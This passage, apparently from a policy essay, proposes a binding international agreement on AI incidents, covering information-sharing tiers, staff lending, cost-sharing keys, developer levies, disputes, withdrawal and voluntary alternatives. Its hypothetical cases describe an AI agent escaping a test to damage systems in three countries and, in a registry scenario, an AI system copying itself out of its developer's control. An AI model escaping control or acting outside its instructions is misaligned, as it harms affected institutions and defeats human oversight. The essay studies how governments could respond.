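| "Gray Area" | Test results after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Companies' reports of cyber incidents, test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights | Withhold from the Network by default, perhaps share with close allies |

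The information that matters most in an emergency falls mainly in the third tier. Thurnherr placed companies' incident reports there because details of a developer's weaknesses could help someone steal its models, but she accepted that less detailed reports might be shareable. A warning that a model has broken into a hospital's systems in another country need not reveal how the developer protects its own.

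The tiers could therefore apply to stages of an incident instead of categories of document. Every member would receive the short warning. An affected state would also receive the relevant logs and a description of the method the agent used, and would agree to use them only for investigation and repair. Weights and unreleased models would stay in the home state. Thurnherr wrote for institutes that depend on companies' goodwill, and she expected her tiers to change if the institutes gained power to compel disclosure.

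### Staff and testing capacity

An unlimited duty to help would deter the members with the most to lend. Just Security's qualifier, "within their domestic capabilities", avoids this but leaves almost no duty, because each state decides what it can manage. A fixed minimum of help is more useful. Each member might name two specialists who can join a foreign investigation at a day's notice, for up to two weeks, and reserve a set amount of computing capacity. Meeting larger requests would stay voluntary.

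The agreement should set default terms for lending staff, because neighbouring countries rarely settled their own terms in time under the EU's gas rules. The affected state would direct the work on its territory and protect visiting staff from lawsuits. The lender would pay salaries, and any common fund would reimburse travel and computing costs.

Testing a model requires access to it. The home state's institute could run tests on an affected state's behalf, within an agreed number of days, and return the results. This is much easier to promise than handing over a model, and it avoids the sort of dispute that interrupted British testing for at least 17 days in the autumn of 2026. The affected government would have to trust the home state's report, but a specialist from a third member could watch the tests to provide some assurance.

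### The sharing key

In a hypothetical incident, an agent belonging to a developer in the home state escapes from a test and damages systems in three countries. Repairs, investigation and compensation cost €5 million in the home state, €70 million in state A and €25 million in state B. The table shows how four cost-sharing keys would divide the €100 million. In the last row, companies pay, and each figure is the total for developers based in that country. This row assumes that developers in the home state earn 80% of AI revenue across all members, those in A 5% and those in B 15%.

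| Key | Home state (€ million) | State A (€ million) | State B (€ million) | Who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By damage | 5 | 70 | 25 | A and B, which get no help |
| By location of the developer | 100 | 0 | 0 | The home state |
| Half by damage, half by location | 52.5 | 35 | 12.5 | The home state, unless it gains something else |
| By a levy on developers' revenue | 80 | 5 | 15 | Developers that did nothing wrong, and the home state on their behalf |

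Splitting costs in proportion to damage leaves each country paying what it would have paid anyway, even though it sounds fair. Any formula that helps A and B must shift part of the cost to the home state or to companies.

The same arithmetic applies over many incidents. If a key gives the developer's location a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, the home state pays *w* times the damage abroad. A state's average gain is then

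*w* × (damage that other members' developers cause in it − damage that its own developers cause in other members).

These gains add up to zero across all members. A country that is home to most of the leading developers would almost certainly lose money, whatever the weight, so it would need another reason to join, such as faster warnings or a cap on its companies' liability.

A levy is easier to accept because each developer pays only a small share of its revenue. If developers in the three countries earned €400 billion a year, €100 million would be 0.025% of their revenue, and a company earning €50 billion would owe €12.5 million. Careful developers would still pay for careless ones, but compulsory insurance would reduce that problem. If the responsible developer's insurer paid the first €20 million, the levy would need to raise only €80 million.

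Companies' revenue is easier to verify than damage. A government that could recover its losses from a common fund would have reason to overstate them, so the agreement should cover only documented investigation costs, repair costs and direct financial losses.

### Who should supply the money

The institutes cannot fund a binding incident agreement themselves. The American institute has a small budget, and the research grant Solomon announced for the Canadian institute on 3 December was $2 million.

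Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sets out the objection to having governments pay compensation. Private companies drive AI development for profit, so a taxpayer-funded scheme would make the public carry the losses while the companies kept the gains. It might also make developers less careful. Tran finds much more support among scholars for compensation without proof of fault than for having the state finance it. One exception is harm from activities that governments run or directly benefit from. AISI's July 2026 test was such a case, and if its agents had caused damage, the British government should have paid for it instead of the developers whose models it had chosen to test.

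The members could collect a levy after each incident, as the oil spill system does. They would also need a modest reserve, so that a hospital does not wait for companies to pay the levy, and a cap on each company's yearly payments.

### Decisions, disputes and exit

The agreement should assign each duty to a different decision-maker. Any member with the facts should be able to send a warning without approval, because a vote would delay it. An affected state should decide for itself whether to ask for help. Payments justify a slower procedure, in which a small secretariat finds that an incident meets the threshold and the finding stands unless a large majority of members rejects it within, say, 14 days. Neither the home state nor any one affected state could then block payment alone.

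Britain is a plausible secretariat because it already coordinates the Network, but in that role it would have had to judge its own July test. The role could rotate, or a member with no part in the incident could take over for that case.

Disputes should not delay help. A member that thinks a request is excessive would comply up to the fixed minimum and dispute the request afterwards. Three technical experts could then report within 60 days on whether each side had met its duties, and publish the report without confidential details. Only claims over money could go to arbitration. A member that repeatedly failed to report could lose its own claim on the fund, a penalty the other members can impose without a court.

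The withdrawal clause should take account of the British–American technology deal, which the United States suspended over trade without having to give notice. A binding agreement would require 12 months' notice, keep a departing member responsible for incidents that began before it left, and prohibit suspension for reasons unrelated to AI incidents. A government could still break these terms, but it would have to do so openly.

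### The obstacles

**Institutes cannot commit their governments.** The White House cyber office, not CAISI, asked companies to withhold models from British testers. An executive order of June 2026 also put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the American cyber security agency in charge of a voluntary system that lets the government see advanced models up to 30 days before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order does not make clear whether CAISI's testing will connect to this system. Governments would therefore have to sign the main agreement, a text of a few pages. The institutes could write a technical annex on thresholds, message formats and tests, and update it without new ratification.

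**Most institutes cannot compel developers.** Gomez and colleagues found that in most kinds of incident, only the developer can see the danger early, and that it has the least reason to report it. Members would therefore need domestic reporting laws. The EU has one, and Australia and Britain have announced plans. Until the other members have such laws, an institute could ask each company to add a sentence to its testing contract letting the institute share the facts of an incident with affected governments. If a company refused, the institute would at least know before an emergency.

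**Secrecy law limits sharing.** Officials may face criminal penalties for disclosing classified or commercially confidential material, and a police investigation can make evidence unavailable. Intelligence channels help only the countries that belong to them. The short warning described above contains little that such laws protect, and members could change their laws to explicitly permit sharing it. Logs and test results would be harder to share, and some would probably never reach members outside close alliances. That would leave Kenya with less information than Canada, so the agreement should promise every member only the warning and the results of tests.

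**The home state gains least.** This objection is the hardest to answer. Washington agreed to an alert line with Beijing partly because each side has advanced developers and fears the other's accidents. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, call roughly equal perceptions of risk the best protection against one side demanding concessions for taking part. The United States has no such balance with Kenya or Australia. It would still benefit somewhat, because its allies may detect an American agent's activity before the developer does, and its companies could file one reporting form instead of ten. A cap on developers' liability would benefit it more. Affected states might resist a cap, but they currently have no fund to claim from.

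**Harm from AI is hard to attribute.** Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the American company's legal position is unsettled. Sometimes nobody can identify the model, as in the case of the hostile coding agent, where both the operator and the underlying model are still unknown.

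Attribution matters less for some clauses than for others. A government can send a warning without knowing whose agent it has found. A levy on all developers can pay victims without proof of fault, as the international schemes for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines did. A cost-sharing key based on the developer's location cannot work until the developer is identified, which is another reason to prefer the levy. Even with a levy, someone must decide that an AI system, acting outside its instructions, caused the damage. The attacks on the Canadian government and Britain's benefits department in November probably used AI, but investigators have not said publicly who was behind them. The fund could not pay such claims until investigators did so.

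### The case for staying non-binding

A government that wanted better cooperation on incidents could reasonably decide against a treaty. One reason is that the definitions are not ready. The first serious test of a trigger found gaps in severity scales, in data and in the treatment of gradual harms, and a binding text would lock in whatever definition negotiators chose. Wong's pilot would let countries find out which categories work before they become binding.

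A voluntary system could also produce more information. Thurnherr warns that companies may tell an institute less if they think it shares too much, and a duty to pass on everything would give them reason to think so. OpenAI told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, though no law required it to.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical argument, which is that transparency alone may substantially improve coordination. It draws on experiments in which players had to pool contributions to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how large a contribution would prevent it, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha's explanation is that uncertainty makes each player doubt that the others will act. If that is right, governments and companies mainly need to know what the others will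 do.

His remedy is a public registry of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as two plans that each assume the other party will shut the system down. Exercises and real incidents would lead to revisions.

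Each institute could publish a plan stating when it would warn the others, what number it would call and what help it could offer. This could work well and quickly. No parliament would have to vote, and officials would find contradictions between the plans long before an incident. Other governments could also cite a plan when complaining that an institute had ignored it.

Mengesha also proposes incentives beyond publicity. Companies that filed good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and they could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. These incentives depend on a public authority with power over the companies. No such authority exists over governments, so a government that departed from its plan would face only embarrassment. His argument therefore suits incidents in which everyone wants the same outcome better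 than those in which a government has a reason to stay silent, such as an accident that makes its country's leading company look reckless.

Karson and Koh also prefer a voluntary system, in their case between the US and China, where a binding one is out of reach. They want civilian agencies to run a line that carries only technical facts, imposes no enforceable commitments, and stays in regular use between emergencies, perhaps with technical support from CAISI on the American side. The risk is that calls go unanswered. They recount that China did not answer the Beijing–Washington hotline after American bombs hit its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A duty to answer might not have changed that, since a government angry enough to ignore the calls might also ignore a treaty.

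These arguments are stronger against clauses on lending staff and dividing costs, which involve sums and priorities that governments cannot foresee, than against a duty to warn. For staff and costs, published plans with default terms may be the most that governments will accept. A warning takes few resources, and experience with the Medicare breach gives a fair idea of what it should contain. The best reason to make the duty to warn binding is that officials who are legally required to warn foreign partners within 24 hours can do so without first having to persuade their own minister, a company's lawyers or the press office.

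### An agreement without the United States

The United States seems unlikely to join a binding agreement. Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the country opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Writing in *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI development, though he thinks a new international standards body is realistic.

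The Network's other nine members could still sign the agreement. Without the United States, where most leading developers are based, they would have no promise of tests on American models. But they could warn each other about agents found on their own networks. The EU can already fine developers, and the others could adopt similar laws.

If a developer's home state has not joined the agreement, the members could also place the duty on companies. Each member would require any developer selling AI services in its territory to report incidents that affected any member, wherever the developer was based. OpenAI would then have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, whatever American law required. The rule would be weaker for companies that do not sell to customers in member states and for models not sold there, and some lawyers doubt that the EU's existing rules cover incidents during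 testing.

Members could raise money the same way. If developers earn €100 billion a year from customers in the nine members, a levy of 0.095%, or 95 cents per €1,000 of sales, would cover the €95 million of damage in states A and B in the earlier example. American companies would pay most of it, even though the United States had not signed the agreement.

Washington would probably treat both measures as an attack on American companies, and it could retaliate forcefully, including with the export restrictions it used in June. Developers might also temporarily sell their newest models only at home, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The nine could reduce these risks by starting with the reporting duty, which burdens companies very little, and delaying the levy until an incident showed it was needed. Britain would have the hardest choice, because its testing depends on American goodwill more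 than any other member's does.
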